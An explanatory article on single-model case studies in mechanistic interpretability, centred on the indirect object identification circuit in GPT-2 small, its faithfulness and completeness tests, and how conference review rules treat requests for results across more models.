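# Single-model case studies in interpretability and reviewers' demand for results across models

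## What a circuit study is and why reviewers ask for more models

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the internal parts and steps that cause it. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, so researchers have to recover those mechanisms by experiment. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes much of this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test it.

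Some of the most detailed interpretability work consists of single-model case studies, which analyse one trained network, usually on one behaviour. A well-known example traces how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes a sentence with the right person's name. When researchers submit such a study to a machine learning conference, reviewers often ask whether the finding holds in other networks. There is disagreement about how much weight that question deserves, and it centres on what exactly such a study examines.

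### Networks, weights and seeds

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input into an output. Its architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide each layer is, and which parts feed into which. The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in the operations. They start out random, and training adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples to bring the network's output closer to the correct one. For most language models, the correct output is the next word in existing text.

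Two runs of the same training program can end with different weights because at least the starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. The seed is the number that initializes the random number generator that sets both. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained several network designs repeatedly, changing the seed but keeping the code, settings and source text the same. In their software, changing the seed also changed how the program joined documents into training sequences, so each run had a different set of sequences. Networks that differ only in their seed are sibling models.

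A case study examines a model instance, written $m_{A,\theta,D}$, which *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines as a system with a particular architecture $A$, starting parameters $\theta$ and training dataset $D$. Changing any of the three makes a different instance. A model family is a set of models that one group trained with the same design and data, often in several sizes. For example, the research group EleutherAI trained the ten models in the Pythia family, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on the same collection of English documents.

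A trained model instance is a file of numbers, so two laboratories that download GPT-2 small have exactly the same network, and either can repeat the other's measurements on it.

### From words to scores

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at every position in the text.

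A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP then processes each position separately. The values computed during a run are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt, and the experiments below work by altering them.

After the last layer the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

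$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The gap between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Rome" is 2 higher than the logit for "Paris", "Rome" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Researchers often use the logit gap between a right and a wrong answer to measure an intervention's effect. To produce longer text, the program appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the whole model again.

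### Removing a part and swapping a part

Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's output to see what the model loses. For example, a model given the prompt "The Colosseum is in" might give "Rome" the highest logit. A researcher replaces the output of one attention head with zeros and runs the prompt again. If the logit for "Rome" drops, the head was contributing to it. If the logit stays the same, the head may be irrelevant, or another component may have made up for the loss. Some researchers use the component's average output over a dataset instead of zeros, because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

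Ablation is imprecise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations for a prompt about the Colosseum's location carry several facts at once: that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence concerns a location. Removing a component worsens the model's output if the component matters for any of these, and the researcher cannot tell which.

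Activation patching is more selective because it changes only what differs between two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one activation with the saved value from the same place in the Louvre run. If the top answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Other prompt pairs isolate other information. Pairing the sentence with an Italian version shows where the model represents the language, and pairing "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows which activations determine whether the model names a city or a country. Researchers repeat the procedure across many layers, positions and prompt pairs.

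The direction of the copying matters too, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Nothing else contributes. Patching activations from a run on random words into the run on the proper phrase breaks the completion if it corrupts the head, the neuron or the vector for either word, so each of them is necessary. When patching goes the other way, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its saved value already reflects the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who patched only in this second direction would find the neuron and overlook the head.

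A circuit is a subset of a network's components (such as heads and neurons) and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out one behaviour. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define circuits as sub-graphs of the network that consist of features, their term for the smallest units of representation, and the weights connecting them. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a looser usage, common in the literature, in which a circuit is any collection of components responsible for a behaviour, even if a smaller collection would also produce it.

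A researcher usually begins a circuit study by patching components one at a time, on closely matched prompts, to find candidates for the circuit. To confirm the proposed circuit, the researcher then corrupts everything outside it at once, on a wider range of prompts, and checks whether the behaviour remains. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Real circuits are much messier than the Nobel example, and confirming them can take a lot of work.

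Even for a very faithful circuit, the evidence comes from one set of prompts and one set of weights. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results support no statement about behaviour outside the prompts used. A paper may claim more than this, and often its title alone does, by referring to "language models" in general. The scope of a claim is the set of models and inputs it is said to cover, and reviewers who ask for more models are usually questioning that scope.

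### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other fields. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest. Under its *2025 Reviewer Guidelines*, several reviewers assess each submission without seeing the authors' names. Each reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, asks questions, and grades quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. Reviewers also give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

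A careful study of one network can easily score in the middle of the overall scale. A 4, "borderline accept", is for a technically solid paper whose merits outweigh faults such as "limited evaluation", and a 3, "borderline reject", is for one whose faults of this kind outweigh its merits. The guidelines set no minimum number of models, so each reviewer has to judge whether an evaluation is limited.

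The authors then see the reviews and respond in writing, and reviewers can change their scores during the discussion that follows. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a group of submissions, summarises the case in a meta-review and makes the initial decision with a senior area chair. The two chairs give weight to agreement among the reviewers but can decide against it.

NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which area chairs write a first meta-review before the authors respond. The meta-review separates critical concerns, such as a possibly incorrect proof, from other concerns, some of which authors may ignore, such as a request for an additional experiment that the area chair considers irrelevant. An area chair can therefore say early on whether acceptance depends on a second model. Authors still have little time to run one. In the timetable from NeurIPS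 (2026), reviews came out on July 22 and the response period closed on July 27, followed by another week of discussion.

A request for more models can fall under either the quality or the significance criterion in the NeurIPS (2026) general guidelines. Under quality, reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims, so authors can respond by adding evidence or by narrowing the claim to the model they studied. Under significance, reviewers ask whether the results matter to other researchers, and narrowing the claim may strengthen that objection.

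### The worry about accidents and the worry about shallowness

Sellam and colleagues (2021) described the general form of the reviewers' worry in *The MultiBERTs*, which released 25 retrained copies of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They argue that an experiment on one trained network supports conclusions about that network, but not necessarily about the procedure that produced it, meaning the architecture, the training data, the method of setting the starting weights and the objective. In the case of circuits, there may be several workable ways to arrange a computation, and training may have settled on one by chance. A paper's description of that arrangement could then be correct in every detail but not apply to another network trained the same way. Repeating the experiment on the same weights would not reveal this problem, because the arrangement would be the same each time.

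Trott applies a distinction from psychology between research that describes an individual case and research that seeks general laws. He concedes that generality is not an issue for a study meant only to describe one network. But he thinks interpretability researchers mostly want to make general claims, and that they lack an agreed basis for saying which other models should share a circuit found in GPT-2. Supporting universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same circuits, requires evidence from more than one network.

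The opposing worry is that a demand for breadth changes what researchers do. Tracing one mechanism means following particular heads on particular prompts and revising the hypothesis when something does not fit. Comparing ten networks requires a measurement that works the same way in all of them, which tends to mean a single score. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn illustrate the risk of relying on single scores in a young field with Anscombe's quartet, a set of very different datasets that share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. Interpretability has no settled list of quantities worth measuring, and researchers can measure something carefully without showing that it tracks the property of interest. Two networks might get the same score for different reasons, and researchers who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that the networks work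 the same way.

Olah and Jermyn write about qualitative evidence in general and do not discuss how many models a paper should cover. They admit that it is very easy to fool oneself in qualitative research, and they suggest looking for patterns too intricate to be noise or a product of the measuring method, as cells were under the first microscopes. Such a pattern is a good reason to believe that a structure exists in the network under study, but it gives much less reason to expect the same structure in a sibling network. The argument for depth therefore does little to address the worry that a finding is an accident of one network, though studying more networks does not fix a poor measurement either.

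### Four kinds of generality

A reviewer who asks "Does this generalise?" may want any of at least four different experiments. The easiest to run is a test of the same model on new prompts, with different wording, different names or longer sentences. If the circuit fails on these prompts, the explanation is incomplete even for the model studied, so limiting the claim to one model does not remove the need for this test.

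A test on other seeds keeps the architecture and the training text but changes the random numbers. Trott calls such models "minimally different", and they provide the most direct evidence of whether a circuit was an accident of training, but developers do not release them for most models. A test on other sizes usually stays within a model family but uses a network with more layers, wider layers or both, which may give a mechanism more capacity or more competition from other mechanisms. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads specialise during training, treats seeds and sizes as separate checks, with one replication across seeds of the smallest Pythia model and another in a Pythia model with roughly thirty times as many parameters.

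Models with other architectures are the most distant comparison, and the results are the hardest to interpret. Switching to another developer's model generally changes the design, training data and size all at once, so any of these could explain why a circuit is missing. Finding the circuit despite these differences is more impressive, but the result still depends on what the researcher counts as the same circuit.

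A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another. It could appear in every sibling model but stop working when someone rewords the prompt, or it could work with every rewording but exist in only one model.

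## One case study and its review: the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. They posted the paper in November 2022, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference, published it in 2023. Most of them worked at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, and they believed this was the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Many later circuit studies reuse the task. A critical reviewer found real faults in the paper that had nothing to do with the number of models.

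### The task

A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". John is the subject of the main clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling them with names from a list of 100 English first names and with common words for places and objects. Every name was one token long, and either person could be named first.

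A short algorithm solves every prompt of this kind:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The algorithm does not use grammar or the meaning of "gave". It works because the subject's name always appears twice in these prompts and the indirect object's name only once. Wang and colleagues claim that a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small implements it.

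Their main measure is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. GPT-2 small is noticeably worse at producing the right name. The average probability of that name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words that are not names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which appears to count a success only when the right name is the model's next token, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

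### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Ordinary activation patching overwrites a head's output for every later component, so it cannot show whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised a narrower method, path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and on a matching prompt with three unrelated names and no repeats, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". They then inserted one head's output from the second run into the first while holding all the other attention heads at their original values, so the change could reach its destination only directly or through the MLPs. If the logit difference fell, that route carried information the task needs.

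GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. When the authors patched the direct path from each head to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them raised the logit difference. On average, these three gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object, and the authors suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the authors computed what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The authors called these three heads name movers.

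Two other heads instead lowered the logits of the names they attended to. "Interpretability in the Wild" speculates that these negative name movers help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An attention head compares a query vector from its own position with a key vector from each position it can read, and it attends most where the two match. It then copies information from there as a third vector, the value. Patching the routes into the name movers' queries revealed four heads in the middle layers, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), that steer the name movers away from the subject.

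These heads could be sending the name movers either of two messages: "avoid the name John" or "avoid the position where John first appeared". Wang and colleagues separated the messages by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts in which one was correct and the other reversed. With the position reversed and the name correct, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so on average the model now favoured the wrong person. With the name reversed and the position correct, it fell only to 1.77. Reversing both brought it to −3.16. A simple sum fits these results well:

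$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Similarly, $t$ is 1 if the name information is correct, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if the name is unrelated. The network discards the repeated name, as the algorithm requires, but mostly by tracking its position.

The authors traced the position information further back to two groups of heads that are active at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads work indirectly. A previous token head has already recorded, at the word "and", that the preceding word was "John", and the induction head finds that record. Other researchers had previously described induction heads as continuing a repeated sequence by predicting the word that followed last time. In this circuit their output points to a position, a use the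 authors had not expected.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous token | 2 | At "and", record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find that record and pass on the position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
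| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over some of the copying if the name movers fail |

One of the duplicate token heads and two of the induction heads have blurred attention patterns, and the authors label them "fuzzy".

### Backup heads and the count of 26

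The authors found the backup name movers by accident. To check for name movers they had missed, they ablated the three they knew of at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before the ablation took over the copying. The authors kept the eight with the largest effects after the ablation, using a cut-off of 2% that they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the ordinary name movers.

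A researcher who relied on ablation alone could easily have concluded that the name movers were irrelevant. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that the backups arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so rewards redundancy, but it does not test this. Studying one finished network cannot settle the question, because the explanation is a claim about how training works. In the comments on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a discussion of the paper with its authors, a reader recalls co-author Arthur Conmy mentioning that GPT-Neo, another language model, also seems to have backup heads. The commenters understood that GPT-Neo was trained without dropout. If both remarks are right, dropout cannot be the only cause.

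The classes in the table add up to 26 heads, the number in the 2022 preprint. Wang and colleagues' abstract in the ICLR record gives 28, also in seven classes, and describes IOI as a task that "requires logical reasoning", a phrase missing from the preprint's abstract. The abstract of a NeurIPS workshop version, also called *Interpretability in the Wild*, has the same wording and number of heads. Most likely, both conferences kept the text of an early draft and the authors later revised the circuit, though neither version explains the change.

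The preprint also describes the circuit as 1.1% of the network, but that figure counts each head separately at every token position. The circuit's 26 heads are about 18% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three numerical tests for the finished circuit. In their notation, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average logit difference over IOI prompts. To run the circuit alone, they ablated every attention head outside it and left the MLPs in place.

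They replaced each ablated output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have been misleading, because every such prompt repeats a name and the average retains information about that repetition. An earlier version of the work used that average, and ablating the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to do very little.

**Faithfulness** is the gap between the model's score and the circuit's:

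$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance by this measure.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit a large part of the mechanism. Suppose a model computes the answer twice, in two identical sub-circuits, and needs only one of them. Either sub-circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, and a researcher who found one would have no reason to look for the other. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the following score should be small:

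$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. In the example with two sub-circuits, removing the known one leaves no heads in the circuit, but the model can still do the task using the other.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing at each step a head whose removal had a large effect. This search found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. With those heads removed, the circuit and the model behaved very differently, so the full model must have other ways of doing the task. The worst subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not identify what the circuit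 was missing.

**Minimality** checks for unnecessary parts. For each component $v$ there should be some subset $K$ of the other components for which removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The subset matters because removing a redundant head may have an effect only after its substitutes are gone. For example, with the other two duplicate token heads already ablated, removing the third cut the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Every head passed, but the authors had set a low threshold. The weakest backup heads passed even though removing them changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the model's score.

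"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports scores for a simpler circuit, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so by faithfulness alone it is the better explanation, with half the heads. Its weakness appeared only in the completeness tests, where random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to reveal it. The greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

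### A prediction from the circuit

If the network finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors.

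This result is good evidence that the model relies on spotting repetition. It is weaker evidence for the circuit itself, and "Interpretability in the Wild" concedes that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also began attending to the second "Mary", which the circuit description does not cover. The model still chose correctly on more than three quarters of these prompts, although step 2 of the algorithm would discard both names, leaving none to output.

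### What the reviewers changed

A researcher who helped the authors answer the ICLR reviewers later wrote an assessment of the paper, giving most of the credit for the improvements to one critical reviewer, who noticed that the paper defined its task incorrectly. The submission described IOI as completing the sentence with "Mary", but the authors had mostly measured whether the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", and this is what their circuit explains.

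GPT-2 small's performance looks very different under the two definitions, with a 49% probability under one and a 99.3% success rate under the other. The method supports only the narrower definition. Replacing a head's output with an average removes information that varies between prompts, such as which name comes next, but keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that a name comes next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. The 2022 preprint still uses the broader definition, although it reports both measures.

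The same reviewer questioned the use of an average logit difference. Faithfulness compares the model's average with the circuit's average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a circuit's logit difference were 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half, its faithfulness gap would be zero even though it was wrong about every prompt. Averaging the size of the error on each prompt would give 2. The researcher who helped with the replies agreed that the IOI circuit does not do well on this stricter measure, but still thought the average was the right choice for explaining why a model succeeds. On this view, variation from prompt to prompt is largely noise that an explanation can leave out. That variation still matters for predicting when the model will fail.

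The programme chairs listed two major concerns from the reviews. The limitations section was thin, and the evidence did not support several of the claims. They told the authors to discuss the limitations more critically and to justify or tone down their claims throughout. They did not list the number of models as a concern, and ICLR accepted a detailed study of a single network.

The problems that the chairs and the critical reviewer raised concerned the paper's account of GPT-2 small. Repeating the experiments on a second model would not have corrected the definition of the task, and the same averaging could have hidden the same errors there. The researcher who helped with the replies came away with a higher opinion of academic peer review. Another interpretability researcher, who counted the paper among the best of 2022, found it hard to read and guessed that conforming to peer review had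 made it worse.

### How much 87% explains

The same assessment warns that percentages like the circuit's 87% can flatter an explanation, and it illustrates the problem with a made-up example. Language models are usually scored by their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. Lower is better. Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10 nats, the full model has a loss of 2.1, and the part of the model that researchers claim to understand has a loss of 2.6. The share of the loss recovered is:

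$$\frac{10 - 2.6}{10 - 2.1} = \frac{7.4}{7.9} \approx 93.7\%$$

An explanation that recovers 93.7% of the gap between random guessing and the full model could still miss every ability that distinguishes a large model from a small one. Random guessing is such a poor baseline that even a crude model closes most of the gap, and those abilities may all lie in the last half nat. A model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also achieve a loss of 2.6 nats. A fairer comparison would be with the smallest ordinary model that does as well as the explained part.

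The warning applies to the IOI circuit with some adjustment, because the circuit is scored by logit difference rather than loss. On average, the full model makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the circuit makes it about 22 times as probable. That drop is small if the question is how the model tells the names apart, but the score is weak evidence of whether the circuit contains anything that a much smaller network would lack.

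The score also depends on how strictly the researcher isolates the circuit. Variengien, a co-author of the paper, later tested it with causal scrubbing, a method that Redwood Research developed partly in response to this project. He gave the circuit the correct prompt and gave every path outside it a prompt with the same template but random names. His test also allowed only the connections between heads shown in the paper's diagram, while the original faithfulness test had let heads inside the circuit interact freely. The logit difference fell to 1.85, half that of the full model, with a standard deviation of 2.13 across prompts. That spread suggests that the scrubbed model preferred the wrong name on a substantial minority of prompts. In a stricter version, which also restricted the paths through the MLPs, 22% of the original difference remained.

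The drop from 87% to 50% occurred with the same model and the same kind of sentence. The heads that Wang and colleagues found clearly matter, but the diagram of how they connect is less complete than the faithfulness score suggests.

### What the study established about GPT-2 small

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. "Interpretability in the Wild" measures their direct effect on the answer, shows where they attend, and confirms from the weights that they copy names in general. It also tests the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads outside the IOI task, on random sequences of tokens repeated twice. Most of them did what their names suggest, but the fuzzy duplicate token head did not stand out. The paper omits further checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

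The paper also does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and it leaves the MLPs almost entirely unexamined. Ablating most of the MLPs one at a time did little harm, but ablating all except the first together made the model prefer the wrong name, with an average logit difference of −1.1. The 26 heads therefore cannot do the task without the later MLPs.

The range of prompts was also narrow. All the results are averages over 15 templates, and Wang and colleagues later said that the model probably uses slightly different circuits for different templates. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuit works surprisingly well on altered prompts, which supports the choice of heads but makes it less likely that the three-step algorithm fully describes what those heads do. Wang and colleagues had also chosen IOI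 largely because it looked easy to interpret, a practice they call "streetlight interpretability". Their success is therefore weak evidence that researchers could explain an arbitrary behaviour of GPT-2 small in the same way.

The study did not test sibling models, so it cannot show whether the position pointers or the eight backup heads are typical of this design or an accident of one training run. It did include a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. Only a few heads directly affected the answer there too, but some of them did not attend to either name, which suggested a more complicated mechanism. The authors still expected many of the phenomena they had found to appear more widely, and they compared GPT-2 small to the model organisms of biology, species that researchers study closely to learn about others.

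## What reviewers are told to ask for and what they ask for

The chairs who handled the indirect object paper at ICLR asked for better-supported or more modest claims rather than a second network. This is consistent with the written rules at the large venues, which direct reviewers to compare the evidence with the claim and set no minimum number of models. Actual reviews follow the rules less closely. Unjustified requests for extra experiments are the most common weak criticism that researchers have catalogued in reviews of language research.

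The most detailed rules come from natural language processing (NLP). Its main conferences belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and most of them collect reviews through ACL Rolling Review. Reviewers there use two coded lists, one of common problems in reviews and one of common problems in papers. In a dispute over a single-model study, each side could cite one of these lists.

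### The ACL's rules for reviews and for papers

Entry H13 in ACL Rolling Review's list of review problems is the comment that the authors could also run some extra experiment. Anyone can think of more experiments, but a paper needs only enough evidence for its claim. ACL Rolling Review therefore asks reviewers to put such ideas under suggestions, not reasons to reject. A reviewer who believes the claim fails without a particular comparison has to justify that belief in the review.

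H14 applies the same reasoning to "closed" models, whose developers release little information about them. A request to include one is reasonable only if it bears directly on the claim. Comparisons with a closed model may mean little, because it could have seen the test questions in training. Many research questions also require more openness than the best models offer. Circuit research is one example, since activation patching requires access to the values inside the network.

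H10 covers papers that test a method only on a language other than English. Doubts about whether the results carry over to other languages apply equally to papers that use only English. ACL Rolling Review considers work on any single language valuable, both for its practical use and for what it may add to the understanding of language in general. The parallel with single-model studies is imperfect because a language has speakers who benefit from the work, whereas few people depend on GPT-2 small. A study of that model therefore has to rely more on its theoretical value.

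H16 concerns limitations. A paper without a limitations section risks rejection before review, so a single-model study will normally have to list its use of one model as a limitation. Reviewers should not simply copy that limitation into their list of weaknesses. If they think that testing only one model invalidates the work, they have to argue why.

The list of paper problems gives reviewers grounds to object. Under M4, "unmotivated selection", a paper may cover a limited number of models, but its authors must explain why they chose them, and the explanation must fit the scope of their claims. A reviewer who would have preferred other models has no valid complaint if the choice suits the claims. Under R2, reviewers should object when the sample does not represent the population that the claim is about, for example when a paper tests large language models (LLMs) of a certain size and draws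 conclusions about LLMs in general. A paper that examines GPT-2 small and draws conclusions about "language models" has the same fault.

Authors could defend using GPT-2 small by citing earlier circuit papers that used it. That may not be enough, because reviewers may also challenge a method that follows a bad precedent.

### Whether the claim depends on the missing experiment

ACL Rolling Review gives reviewers a test that reconciles the two lists. Almost any paper would be more complete with some addition, so reviewers should count an omission against a paper only if its argument depends on what was left out. Whether a paper on the indirect object circuit passes this test depends on what the paper claims.

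| Possible claim | Evidence it depends on |
|---|---|
| Three heads in GPT-2 small copy the indirect object's name | Experiments on GPT-2 small with varied prompts |
| GPT-2 models of every size choose between the names in this way | The same analysis in the larger GPT-2 models |
| Dropout causes backup heads | Networks trained with and without dropout |
| Language models in general choose between the names in this way | Networks from several model families |

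A reviewer could fairly reject a paper that tests one network but makes the claim about language models in general. If the paper claims only that three heads in GPT-2 small copy names, a request for a second model family belongs under suggestions. The paper can also include the claim about dropout as an untested suggestion, as Wang and colleagues did, because the ACL rules allow clearly marked speculation.

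The test works only if authors and reviewers agree on what the claim is. If the methods section names GPT-2 small but the title refers to "language models", the authors may believe they made a narrow claim while the reviewer objects to a broad one, and each can cite the paper in support. Changing the title would resolve the objection with almost no effort.

Reviewers may accept a claim but find it uninteresting, and ACL Rolling Review asks them to score soundness and excitement separately. A reviewer who gives a low soundness score must describe a major fault, but excitement is a matter of taste and needs no explicit reason. Under these rules, a reviewer who is bored by small models can give a study of one a low excitement score, and let that affect the overall recommendation, but cannot call the study unsound for using a small model. When ACL introduced the two scores in 2023, the programme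 chairs hoped to publish every sound paper at least in Findings, a companion publication, and to reserve the main conference for the most exciting ones. Narrowing a claim could therefore save a paper from rejection but keep it out of the main conference.

The reproducibility score measures whether someone could repeat the same experiment and get roughly the same results, so it does not require other models either. ACL Rolling Review uses a different word, replicability, for getting similar results on different models or data.

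Over time, the rule on extra experiments has placed more of the burden on reviewers. In the 2022 version, a request was fair if the existing experiments were not enough to support the claim. Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, in *ACL’23 Peer Review Policies*, kept that principle and warned that such criticism is particularly damaging to short papers. The current version also requires reviewers to justify any comparison they consider essential. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report a review that breaks such rules, and the area chair considers the report in the meta-review.

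### NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and TMLR

The general machine learning venues have shorter rules, but they also hold that claims must match evidence. According to the NeurIPS checklist for authors, *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist*, a paper's claims should match its results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize". An author who studied one network therefore has to consider the scope of the claim before a reviewer raises it.

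For 2026, NeurIPS also asks authors to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for all five but interpret the criteria differently for each, and nobody can change the type after submission. No type is specifically for case studies. Most circuit papers would probably fall under General, where *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) places *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an experimental study of pruned subnetworks. Reviewers would then ask the ordinary questions about quality and significance.

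Concept & Feasibility is the most tolerant of narrow experiments. It is for highly original ideas that are too broad for one paper to validate. NeurIPS gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual architecture. Its inventors tested it on variants of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and deliberately left other tasks and designs unexplored. Papers of this type must still meet a high standard of originality and significance. A paper that introduced a new way of tracing circuits might meet it, but one that used established methods to trace another circuit in GPT-2 small probably would not.

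Use-Inspired papers address a real need outside the conference's community, and for them too, narrow data can be acceptable. One of NeurIPS's examples is a climate emulator tested extensively on "a single, well-chosen dataset". The dataset suited the purpose of the work, and ACL Rolling Review requires the same of a choice of models. Few circuit studies have a comparable user outside the research community.

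A researcher who looks for a published circuit in another network and does not find it might submit the paper to NeurIPS under the Negative Results type. That type also has strict requirements. The finding must contradict a popular belief, and the paper must support it with deeper analysis, because reporting only that an experiment failed is not enough. If most researchers already doubt that a circuit is universal, its absence from a second model may not be surprising enough to qualify.

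Other conferences have used contribution types to keep reviewers from judging unusual papers by the wrong standards. The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) tells its 2026 area chairs not to penalise a paper for lacking features that are not central to its declared type. ACL 2023 had a type for model analysis and interpretability, and used it to match papers with reviewers who wanted that kind of work. Those reviewers may still ask for more models, but they are less likely to expect a paper on a circuit to look like a paper on a new method.

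The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has no contribution types in its 2026 main track. It tells reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact, so a careful study of one network could earn the top mark for soundness and a lower one for significance. It also tells them to reward authors for disclosing limitations. Reviewers should ask ideally three to five questions, limited to those whose answers would probably change their evaluation, and should explain how. A reviewer who asks whether a circuit exists in Llama would have to explain how a yes or a no would change the score.

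ICML's scale of overall scores is less favourable to single-model studies. It gives "limited evaluation" as its example of a weakness that reduces a paper to a weak accept, and it requires a good or excellent evaluation for a full accept. As at NeurIPS, the reviewer decides whether using only one model makes an evaluation limited.

ICLR is more explicit about extra experiments. Its 2026 reviewers may request them, but the new work should be limited in scope, validate existing results more thoroughly, and not significantly change the submission. Repeating a finished measurement on a few models from the same family could meet these conditions. Tracing the circuit from scratch in another model family is much less likely to meet them, because it could produce a second case study with its own attention heads and explanation.

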